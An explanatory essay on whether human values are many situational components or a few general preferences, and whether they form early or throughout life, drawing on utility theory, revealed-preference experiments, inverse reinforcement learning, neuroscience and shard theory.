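# Are human values many or few, and are they formed early or throughout life?

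## What a value is, and the two questions about it

Human values are whatever steadily inclines people toward some options over others. The term covers both a lifelong commitment to justice and a liking for window seats. Psychologists measure values with questionnaires, economists infer them from choices, and philosophers argue over which ones deserve respect. More recently, AI researchers have begun to study them because they want to build systems that act on human values.

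Researchers disagree about two questions. The first is whether a person has many narrow values, each active only in some situations, or a few general preferences that apply nearly everywhere. The second is whether people learn their values mainly in childhood and youth and then keep them, or go on relearning them throughout life. Both debates are hard for outsiders to follow, partly because the participants don't all mean the same thing by "value".

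### One word for several things

Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, reviewed the psychological literature on values and called its inconsistency over definitions "epidemic". More recently, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values".

The broadest definition of "value" comes from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory, an account of how people learn their values from reward. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), they take values to be influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. By that definition, a pull toward a donut that starts when you see it and fades in the next room is a small value.

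The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, known for a list of ten basic values, would not count the pull toward the donut as a value. Schwartz (2022) defines values as desirable goals that go beyond any specific action or situation, serve as standards for judging people and events, and are ranked by importance. His ten include security and hedonism. Hedonism might well lie behind that pull, but the pull is a desire for one particular object in one situation.

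Decision theorists use a simpler concept, the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A). In this simplest version, the numbers represent only the order of her preferences. Scores of 2 and 1 are therefore equivalent to scores of 900 and 3, and one person's scores can't be meaningfully compared with another's. The numbers also don't explain why she prefers one outcome to another.

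Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the chooser cherishes only that. The paper then narrows the definition to a set of such criteria that a person often attends to together in one kind of situation. Under this definition, "honesty" can cover several values. One person who claims it might attend to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misread the words, and a third to whether speaking feels true to who they are.

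A good part of the disagreement is about what the word "value" means. In an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes separated two common meanings: everything a person wants, and what a person would name if asked about their deepest values. He described two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit. One manages it, and the other smokes for the rest of his life. People can agree that both brothers have had cravings and wanted to be rid of them, yet disagree about whether the brothers have similar or opposite values, because they disagree about which of these desires to call a value. The same is true of the donut. Schwartz can accept that the pull exists, and Pope and Turner can accept that people who fill in a questionnaire will rank security against pleasure.

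Other disagreements remain whichever vocabulary is used. One is whether the general principles influence a person's choices or only summarise the small pulls. This amounts to asking how many components an observer needs to predict what someone will do in an unfamiliar situation. Another is when those components formed and how easily they still change. Choosing a vocabulary also doesn't settle the moral question of which inclinations deserve weight. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to distinguish values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. They object that a bare preference ordering lumps all of these together, so someone who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same whether ambition or social pressure drives the choice.

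The broad definition at the start (whatever steadily inclines a person toward some options over others) leaves all of these questions open. "Steadily" excludes a one-off whim, but not the pull toward a donut if that pull returns whenever donuts are around.

### A skipped dessert at three grains

A woman is having dinner with two colleagues. The waiter offers chocolate cake and she says no.

A fine-grained account treats a person's values as many small components that switch on and off with the situation, so it explains her choice with a long list. The smell from the next table and the memory of a very good cake in the same restaurant drew her toward the cake. A full stomach, the calorie count on the menu, the fact that neither colleague had ordered anything, the time of the last train, and a slight pride in having refused the week before weighed against it. A complete list might run to dozens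 of entries, most of which would play no part on another evening. If the older colleague had asked for a slice, she might well have had one too.

A coarse account describes a person's values by a few general preferences, or by one utility function. In Schwartz's terms, she ranks conformity and security, which are associated with order and self-restriction, above hedonism. This ranking applies to her generally, not just at the restaurant, so it should also show in how she spends money and plans her weekends. Schwartz also holds that a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context, which makes the contrast with the long list less sharp. He adds that people seldom notice their values in everyday decisions until two that they cherish conflict, so she may not have thought about conformity at all.

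The utility description is the shortest: the outcome without cake has a higher number than the outcome with it.

All three can be true together, because a number can summarise a ranking of principles, and a principle can summarise many pulls. Klingefjord and colleagues cite choice theorists who have shown how to calculate preferences from an underlying set of values. Decision theorists can also include as much context as they like by treating "cake while the colleagues abstain" and "cake while the colleagues indulge" as separate outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this move from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that if the setting changes how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include the setting. But the more of the setting each outcome includes, the less a utility function fitted to this dinner implies about the next one.

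The accounts differ mainly in what they predict. Suppose the same woman is offered the same cake in her sister's kitchen. If a few stable priorities explain her refusal, she will probably refuse again. If situational pulls explain it, her choice will depend on which of those pulls are also present in the kitchen. Even a hundred dinners in the same restaurant couldn't show which explanation is right, so an observer would have to follow her through many different kinds of situation.

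### How reward shapes a person who does not want it

Many explanations of where inclinations come from draw on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from the results of their actions. Its central concept is reward, an internal signal that strengthens or weakens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Some things trigger this signal without any learning, such as a sweet taste when one is hungry. A genetically specified source of reward like this is called an innate drive.

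De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the learning step with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. "Value" has yet another meaning in this field: the value V of a situation is the reward the learner expects from that point on. After each event the learner computes an error,

δ = [r + V(next situation)] − V(present situation),

and adds it to the value of the present situation. The sound means nothing to the mouse at first, so V(sound) is 0. The cheese delivers a reward r of 1, with nothing further to expect after it. The error is 1, and V(sound) rises to 1. The next time, the sound predicts the cheese perfectly, the error is 0, and the mouse learns nothing new. If the cheese then fails to arrive, the error is −1 and the sound loses its promise. (Working versions of the rule add only a fraction of the error each time, so expectations move gradually.)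 The rule has some biological support, since the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, tracks this error.

The mouse had one obvious cue to learn about, but a person may have many thoughts and decisions before a reward. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of them the reward strengthens. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as looking forward to the company or noticing that the shop was close, more likely in similar situations. If this happens often enough, the person develops an inclination toward evenings out with friends, which is a value in the broad sense.

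Those thoughts were about friends, a shop and a slice of pizza, not about reward, so the habits that grow from them are about friends and pizza too. If a person went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought, and the person might over time come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner expects this to be less common. He compares it with evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes without producing organisms that aim to spread them. He uses the same reasoning to explain why most people would turn down a device that stimulated their reward circuitry directly, because they care about dogs, for example, and can see that they would stop caring about them if they used the device.

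The scope of the argument is open to dispute. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to learning methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. People do plan, so applying the conclusion to them requires further argument. Turner also grants that many people seem to care about reward at least weakly, and he thinks most would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses an exchange in which the writer Gwern Branwen argued that, for a broad range of learning algorithms, reward is what the system pursues.

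De Font-Reaulx separates the signal from the aim differently, by treating reward as evidence. On this view, a reward signal informs the mind about how good something is without being what the mind is after, just as light on the retina informs a person about distance without being what the person sees. An artificially produced reward would resemble an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. The view also allows people's wants to change without any new reward. For example, someone who wants a donut might want it less after reading "600 calories" on the label. If that is right, reasoning can directly change what a person wants, and a full history of someone's rewards would not be a full account of their values.

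### Grain and timing are separate questions

The early-fixing account holds that people learn their values mainly in childhood and youth, and that those values change little afterward. The continuous-learning account holds that rewards keep reshaping values throughout life, so that an adult's values reflect adult experience. Either account is compatible with either view about grain, even though small learned pulls sound changeable and general principles sound permanent.

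| | Values stay largely put after youth | Experience keeps reshaping values |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-grained** | Many small values tied to situations, most of them in place by adulthood | Many small values tied to situations, with new ones forming as life brings new situations |
| **Coarse** | A few priorities, or one ranking, that hold for life | A few priorities, or one ranking, that major experiences can replace |

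In the same thread as Byrnes, Pope argues that people have many values and learn them early. He thinks each value applies to a particular range of decisions. A child who has learned not to steal already has a value that guides decisions about stealing, so if the same person encounters utilitarianism at twenty, the new theory has to fit around the old rule. As a person's values cover more kinds of decisions, they leave less room for new ones, which is why he thinks childhood matters most and values change less easily with age. Klingefjord and colleagues also describe values as small and contextual, but they argue that people keep forming them throughout life. People who become parents or doctors, in their view, develop values specific to parenting or medicine, and go on learning as they understand better what matters to them.

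The traditional economic model treats values as coarse and stable. Smart and colleagues, who criticize the model, describe it as giving a person a single utility function and preferences that change little over time. It mostly takes those preferences as given and, unlike the early-fixing account, doesn't explain their stability by what happens in childhood. For the coarse and changing combination, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person's values, and Pettigrew proposes that people should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. Neither idea requires values to have many components, since a person could have one overall ranking at thirty and a different one at forty.

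The two questions are logically independent, but how finely we divide values affects whether we see them change. Suppose a man moves from a city to a village and starts going to church. A coarse description would show tradition rising in his ranking of values, but a fine-grained one might show no change, because he has always felt a pull to do as his neighbours do, and his new neighbours go to church.

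Even when someone changes their answer to an identical question, it is unclear whether their values have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six cases twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a span of up to two weeks, departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to be settling on a simpler rule, while others seemed to vary more or less at random. To show that values change over decades, researchers have to find more than this short-term variation.

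Both questions matter to anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values. The builders must choose an alignment target, which is the description of human values that the system is trained or built to serve, and any such description assumes an answer to both questions. Of the papers that Smart and colleagues read, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% relied on maximising utility, both of which describe values coarsely. They also judged that 53% treated values as static, though this figure is uncertain because their readers agreed on the point only 51% of the time. If values are many and tied to situations, a system that learns one overall ranking can apply a value in a situation where it doesn't belong. If values keep changing, a system that learned them only once will eventually act on values the person no longer holds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people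 may form some of their preferences by interacting with the system itself. Constant updating doesn't solve the problem either, as Keswani and colleagues show. When the same person gives two different answers a week apart, the system should follow the later one if the person has thought again, but should probably ignore it if the person was tired.

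## One utility function per person

The case for describing a person by a single utility function starts from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose results are uncertain. A person's preferences among them must be complete and transitive, as a simple ranking already requires, and must meet two further conditions:

- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
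- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 20% chance of A to a 20% chance of B when the other 80% is the same in both. The same goes for any other percentage.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p_i u(x_i), where p_i is the chance of outcome x_i. The proof also shows how to find u. Her best outcome, say a weekend by the sea, gets 1, and her worst, an evening of tax forms, gets 0. If she is indifferent between dinner with friends for sure and a 70% chance of the weekend (with a 30% chance of the tax forms), the dinner gets 0.7. The numbers in the simplest version of the theory represent only the order of her preferences, but these also reflect how much risk she would accept to get one thing over another. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

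None of this requires her to have few values or to calculate anything. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry. One argument that she ought to meet the conditions is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up with what she started with but less money.

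The most famous counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais, is to the independence axiom. Many people choose a certain million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. But the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both choices.

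### When many values make one function

Someone can care about a hundred things and still fit a single function. Let v_i(x) be how well option x does by her i-th value, and w_i the weight she gives that value. Then

u(x) = Σ w_i v_i(x)

is a utility function, as long as the weights stay fixed. Merely listing a person's many values is therefore no argument against the coarse account.

Describing a person with one utility function can become difficult when the weights on their values change. Suppose a woman values company and comfort, and company matters less to her when she is alone than when friends are already with her.

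| | Company | Comfort | Total with friends present (weights 1 and 1) | Total when alone (weights 0.3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Going out** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| **Staying in** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |

With friends present, going out scores higher than staying in, 4 to 3, but when she is alone, staying in scores higher, 2.3 to 1.9. Going out scores higher whenever the weight on company is more than half the weight on comfort. Fixed weights either always meet this condition or never do, so no fixed pair reproduces both of her choices. Some changes in weight would not change her choice, though. If the weight on company had dropped only to 0.6, going out would still have scored higher, 2.8 to 2.6.

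Defenders of the coarse account can answer that her weights never changed. Perhaps she cares about company as much as ever, but less of it is available when she starts the evening alone: 0.9 instead of 3 if she goes out, and 0.3 instead of 1 if she stays in. This gives exactly the same totals as a change in weights would, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether her values or her circumstances changed.

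The more general answer is to include the context in the outcomes, an approach the first section credited to John Broome. "Going out with friends present" and "going out when alone" become separate outcomes worth 4 and 1.9. The corresponding versions of staying in are worth 3 and 2.3, and one function covers all four. But this function predicts less. With ten yes-or-no circumstances, each option has 1,024 versions, and we can't use what she does in one version to predict what she will do in another. Hayden and Niv warn that this approach becomes circular, because if value can depend on whatever has just happened, it explains nothing that the recent events didn't already explain.

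A single utility function can keep some of its predictions if a rule states how the weights change. For example, the weight on company could be 0.3, rising to 1.0 when friends are present. This is still one compact function over options and settings, and it applies to evenings nobody has observed yet. But it also describes a value that grows stronger in certain company, as a fine-grained account would. The two accounts then differ only on how many such rules a real person needs.

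Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that a single utility function fails to describe even ordinary purchases. They think people compare options by standards that depend on the occasion, such as a job candidate's worth as a teacher or as a researcher, and that no higher scale connects these standards. They point out that adding a third product to a pair can change how much weight people seem to give each feature. If people valued all features on one scale, the extra product shouldn't affect these weights.

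If people can't trade one standard off against another, they may choose the option that wins on more of them. Suppose someone is comparing three apartments. Apartment A has the best location, the second-most space and the highest rent. B has the second-best location, the least space and the lowest rent. C has the worst location, the most space and the second-lowest rent. A beats B on two standards out of three, B beats C, and C beats A, so a person who chooses this way has no utility function. The example doesn't show that people choose this way, and Walasek and Brown themselves expect such cases to be fairly rare in daily life, because people usually know which standard matters to them at the time.

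### How consistent people's choices are

Economists can test for a utility function without asking people what they want. They use a method called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she likes the first at least as much.

Suppose meat costs 2 a kilo and vegetables cost 1, and a shopper spends 10 on four kilos of meat and two of vegetables. She could have bought two kilos of meat and four of vegetables for 8. The next month the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 on that second basket, although the first would have cost 8. Her purchases imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so no utility function that counts more food as better can explain both.

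The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this one, even when they involve a long chain of baskets. Afriat's theorem, as stated in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), says that a continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if the purchases obey the axiom. Since hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, researchers also measure how far people fall short. The usual score, the critical cost efficiency index, is the fraction to which every budget has to shrink before the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 0.8, so she may have wasted up to 20% of her money.

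In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large test of this kind. Participants made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, and a computer drew a new budget line at random for each decision. Consistency scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. This is in tension with Walasek and Brown's remark that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people's wealth, although a correlation can't show that consistency produced the wealth.

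Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, set a harder task, with 50 decisions and three accounts, only one of which would pay out. This let them apply the same score to three increasingly strict standards:

| Standard | Share of people scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function fits the choices | 63.1% |
| It also never favours a plainly worse gamble | 28.0% |
| It also has the expected-utility form | 16.1% |

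A gamble is plainly worse if another on offer gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some. Only 16.1% of participants made choices that were perfectly consistent with at least one utility function, and nobody met either of the stricter standards perfectly.

For 85.1% of them, the shortfall from the first two standards was larger than the further shortfall from expected utility. Economists have spent decades weakening the independence axiom to accommodate the Allais paradox, but most of the inconsistency here came from failures to meet the first two standards, which are more basic. Nearly two-thirds of the participants behaved almost as if they had a utility function, so the coarse account does respectably as an approximation. The detailed version based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fitted far fewer.

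Even a perfect score in a token task would show only that one utility function fits a person's choices about tokens. To test whether people who are consistent with tokens are also consistent when they shop, Chen and colleagues gave 22 token decisions to 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, for whom they had 24 consecutive months of meat and vegetable purchases. Customers' consistency scores in the task and in the supermarket were uncorrelated, on this index and on three others. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks, involving risk, sharing and food, the scores were moderately correlated across tasks. So consistency seems to depend more on the setting than on the subject of the decision.

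This result is about how consistent people are, not what they want, and part of it may be measurement error. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that measures of individual rationality have only moderate to poor reliability, and two unreliable scores can look unrelated even if the traits they measure are related. Shopping also varies with seasons, discounts and time of day.

Research on attitudes to risk, which Chen and colleagues review, bears more directly on how many preferences a person has. One study of people's deductibles for car and home insurance rejected the idea that a single attitude to risk explained all of them. Another found that people's choices across five kinds of employer-provided insurance were positively correlated with one another, but less strongly with how they invested their retirement savings. People seem to have a general attitude to risk, but much of what they do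 depends on something more specific to each kind of choice.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and works out how to act. "Reward function" here means a numerical score for states and actions, not the brain's internal signal. The method is appealing because a short description of someone's goals can apply in situations where nobody has watched them act, and can let a machine pursue those goals better than the person does.

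The program also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. A common one is noisy rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The woman in the example would then go out on about 73% of evenings with friends present and 40% of evenings alone. With equal numbers of each kind of evening, she would go out 57% of the time. A program without data on who was there would infer that she slightly prefers going out, and so recommend it on evenings when she would rather stay at home.

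That mistake is fixable with better records. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe one that isn't. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Three such pairs always exist. Take the woman who refused the chocolate cake in the first section:

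- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She wanted to refuse.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, with the signs reversed. She wanted the cake, and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She is indifferent. Her reward function is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.

All three predict exactly what she will do in every situation, so even complete knowledge of her behaviour can't tell them apart. A machine that picks the wrong one could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that remains possible.

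We can't discard the two silly readings for being too complicated, because they are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, any explanation has to be about as long as a program for the behaviour itself, and each of the three readings needs only a few more lines. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases, such as why an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so for every sensible account there is an equally simple one in which she wants the exact opposite.

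Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they guess what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small set of them into the machine. They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she calls even though Bob is betting as if he has the one hand that beats it. She may have worked out the odds and want his money, or she may trust his confidence and want him to win because she is in love with him. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning is different.

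The problem applies to fine-grained accounts as well as the coarse one, because anyone who tries to infer a hundred small situational values from behaviour also has to decide which actions were mistakes. It undermines the hope that we could infer a person's utility function from their choices alone, with no prior view of what people are like.

### Reasons and kinds of value

A utility function also leaves out why a person wants things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it doesn't record that she wants the first for the sake of the second. A program that watched her get the shot might infer that she likes being vaccinated for its own sake, and would have no basis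 for predicting that she would also welcome other ways of avoiding flu.

His remedy is to calculate some values from others. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x_i)

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. Her expected utility is −30 without the vaccine and −10 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 20 to her. If she learned she was immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her, although her view of flu would be the same.

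This repairs the coarse account more than it rejects it. De Font-Reaulx disputes the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things nearly everyone wants. Standard expected utility theory can also account for Miriam's case if it treats the vaccination as a lottery over flu and no flu, instead of as an outcome with its own utility. The repair requires her beliefs as well as her wants. It also leaves open what a machine should do for a smoker who wants cigarettes only because he wrongly thinks they are harmless.

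A related complaint is that utility theory treats every kind of value alike. Suppose one vegan avoids animal products for her health, another thinks eating them is wrong, and a third is allergic to animal proteins. If they all choose the same dish at lunch, a utility function fitted to those choices would be the same for each of them. Yet they would respond differently to new medical research or a cure for allergies. Someone who knew what kind of value each choice reflected could predict these differences after a single lunch.

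A utility function that covered all of those situations would distinguish the vegans, so the complaint is about what one can learn from limited evidence. The problem with Miriam is similar in that respect, and listing each person's reasons would help with both.

People refuse to trade off some commitments at all, such as religious commandments, and this is a problem for the theory itself. If a believer wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of breaking a commandment in exchange for a better dinner, her preferences violate the continuity axiom, and she has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

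It is less clear how many people have such preferences. Walasek and Brown report an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a pregnant woman needs treatment for a dangerous brain infection and the treatment raises her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept without hesitation, which suggests to Baron that people trade off even their gravest concerns at some rate. Walasek and Brown answer that she could make the same choice by following a simple rule, without weighing anything. Her choice fits both explanations because the added risk is so small compared with the danger of the infection. A more informative test would be whether people's choices shift smoothly as the risk rises.

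### A common scale in the brain

Economists mostly treat utility as a convenient description of choices, but many neuroscientists have looked for it in the brain. Hayden and Niv name Levy and Glimcher among those who hold that the brain gives each option a value on a single scale, a "common currency", and then compares the values.

There is plenty of evidence for something like this. *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found regions where activity correlates with how much people value an option. Walasek and Brown, who doubt the common currency, acknowledge that the same regions respond to money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. One of these regions is the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the region, describes neurons there that respond to an odour associated with a juice,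 but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

Hayden and Niv reply that many other things rise and fall with value, including attention, arousal and the choice the animal is about to make. They also point to signs that the neurons encode comparisons. In an early experiment, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. If the neurons used one scale for everything, an option's value on that scale shouldn't depend on the alternative, though neurons with a limited range of firing rates might also adjust to whatever is on offer. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which is to check whether two offers of 0.05 ml of juice produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had done it.

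Experiments that interfere with the region have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing the part nearest the midline left choices unchanged. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, concluded that the region does play a role. The two findings may be compatible if different parts of the region do different jobs.

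Hayden and Niv favour an alternative in which people learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. They illustrate it with a learner that has four actions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up always taking the third, so its tendencies to take the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but these tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

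Critics think such theories can't explain every choice. A commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions*, an earlier paper that Hayden co-wrote, argues that the paper's value-free rule fails when people choose between different kinds of goods, as they do whenever they exchange money for food or work.

The coarse account could hold even if the brain has no common currency, just as the billiards player can play well without knowing geometry. But the two theories of learning predict different choices. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them, apparently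 because it had been the better choice in its original pair. A single utility function could fit this result only if an option's value depended on which other option it was paired with when the person learned about it.

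## Shard theory and its many learned values

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 essay, a person's values are a large collection of shards. Each shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and are active in similar situations. A baby might have one shard for drinking juice and others for playing with toys or getting an adult's attention.

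When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host, Daniel Filan, introduced shard theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The 2022 essay, however, is mostly about people.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's first assumption is that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out close to random. The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. Genes lay out the large-scale plan, such as which regions connect to which and how readily they learn, but the circuits that represent a dog or a debt have to form through experience.

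They also assume that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and adjusting when it is wrong. Engineers call this self-supervised learning because the next sensory input is itself the right answer, so no teacher or reward is needed. A child who crawls around an apartment all day learns where things are, whether or not anything good happens there.

Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with rewards from simple innate circuits, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue.

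Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* mentions spiders that spin webs and whales that swim soon after birth, although the genome has room for only a small fraction of the information in the brain's trillions of connections. The small genome supports Pope and Turner's idea of a random start, since genes can't list the connections one by one. The webs may count against it, because they show that a short set of instructions can still produce elaborate behaviour. But spiders have no cortex, and whales may swim mostly with older parts of their nervous system, so neither animal is much evidence about how the human cortex starts out.

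*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) challenges the assumption about reward more directly. It explains human decisions as pattern completion, without any signal that puts a number on how good something is. Given what a person perceives and remembers, the brain fills in what comes next, including the next action. An active goal changes which action completes the pattern. The paper argues that such a theory is simpler than reward theories and can account for everything they explain, but it doesn't try to show that they fit the data worse.

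If the two kinds of theory fit behaviour equally well, we can't use behaviour to choose between them, but the dopamine findings in the first section favour a reward-based explanation of at least some learning. If pattern completion were the whole explanation, people could still have many small values tied to situations, but Pope and Turner would be wrong about how those values form.

The theory is easiest to refute by showing that its assumptions are false. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the rest of the reasoning would have no basis. If evolution had given people many specialised circuits for particular kinds of decision, shards would explain only a small part of what people value.

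### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner describe a baby who comes to like juice. At first she waves her arms more or less at random, and one day she happens to grab a pouch and get some juice into her mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active in her brain just before, including the link between seeing a pouch straight ahead and reaching forward. After enough repetitions, she reaches whenever a pouch is in front of her. This is only a reflex, and it doesn't help when the pouch is off to one side.

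Sometimes, though, she happens to turn her head, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward then strengthens the turn as well as the grab. New habits build on old ones in this way, because any movement that puts the pouch in front of her lets her use the grab she already knows.

Meanwhile she has been learning to predict what she will see, and her model of the room now includes things that are out of view. Once it includes a pouch on the table behind her, the habits that used to respond to the sight of a pouch can respond to the modelled one, so she turns round and crawls to the table. According to the theory, most shards come to depend more on concepts in the model, such as the pouch, than on raw sensations.

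Some years later, she can imagine a series of actions and its likely results before she acts. She might think of asking her father for juice, or of waiting until he leaves the kitchen and opening the fridge herself. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as "bidding" for such plans, a metaphor meaning that the shard makes her more likely to carry out plans that she expects to end in juice. Other shards bid at the same time, so if she has also learned to care about her father's approval, she may decide against opening the fridge.

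Bids can be indirect. If remembering the taste of juice has often led her to choose plans that ended in juice, rewards will have strengthened the habit of remembering it, so the taste will tend to come to mind when she is deciding what to do. But rewards can only strengthen something that has already happened, so if she has never pictured the pouch while deciding, the theory gives no reason to expect her to start.

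Shards are simpler than the agents in some older theories, which divide the mind into several agents with their own goals and plans. Shards share one model of the world and one ability to plan, and many of them are inactive most of the time. The theory also suggests why the weights shifted in the previous section, where company mattered more to a woman when her friends were present. Their presence may activate shards that are inactive when she is alone.

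The order in which rewards arrive matters too. A learner that expects nothing from untried activities and always repeats the best one so far will stick forever with the first activity that rewards it. Children explore far more than that, but a girl who happens to enjoy football at six will spend her afternoons playing it, which can reward her further, and she may never pick up a violin.

Pope and Turner leave open how the planning works, how much weight each shard has and how the bids combine into one decision. The theory can therefore explain why both juice and her father's approval influence the girl at the fridge, but not which influence is stronger.

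### Why the shard concerns juice and not reward

Turner argues that people's habits grow out of what they were thinking about when a reward arrived, which is rarely reward itself. The baby was thinking about a pouch, a table and the taste of juice. She had no concept of reward that credit assignment could have strengthened.

Turner used the same argument to explain why most people would turn down a device that stimulated their reward circuit directly. If someone offers her the device as an adult, the juice shard doesn't motivate her to use it, because using it involves no juice. If she also foresees that she would soon lose interest in everything else, she expects to drink less juice in the coming years, so the shard motivates her to refuse. Many people who have never tried cocaine avoid it in the same way. They know it would probably feel very good, but they don't want to become addicts.

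The argument depends on her having good foresight before she tries the device. Rats with electrodes in this circuit have pressed a lever to switch on the current until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. Shard theory can explain this, because the rats had already pressed the lever and each press strengthened the habit. It would predict the same for a person who tried the device as a baby. Under the theory, this outcome is unlikely only for someone who can foresee the consequences and already cares about other things.

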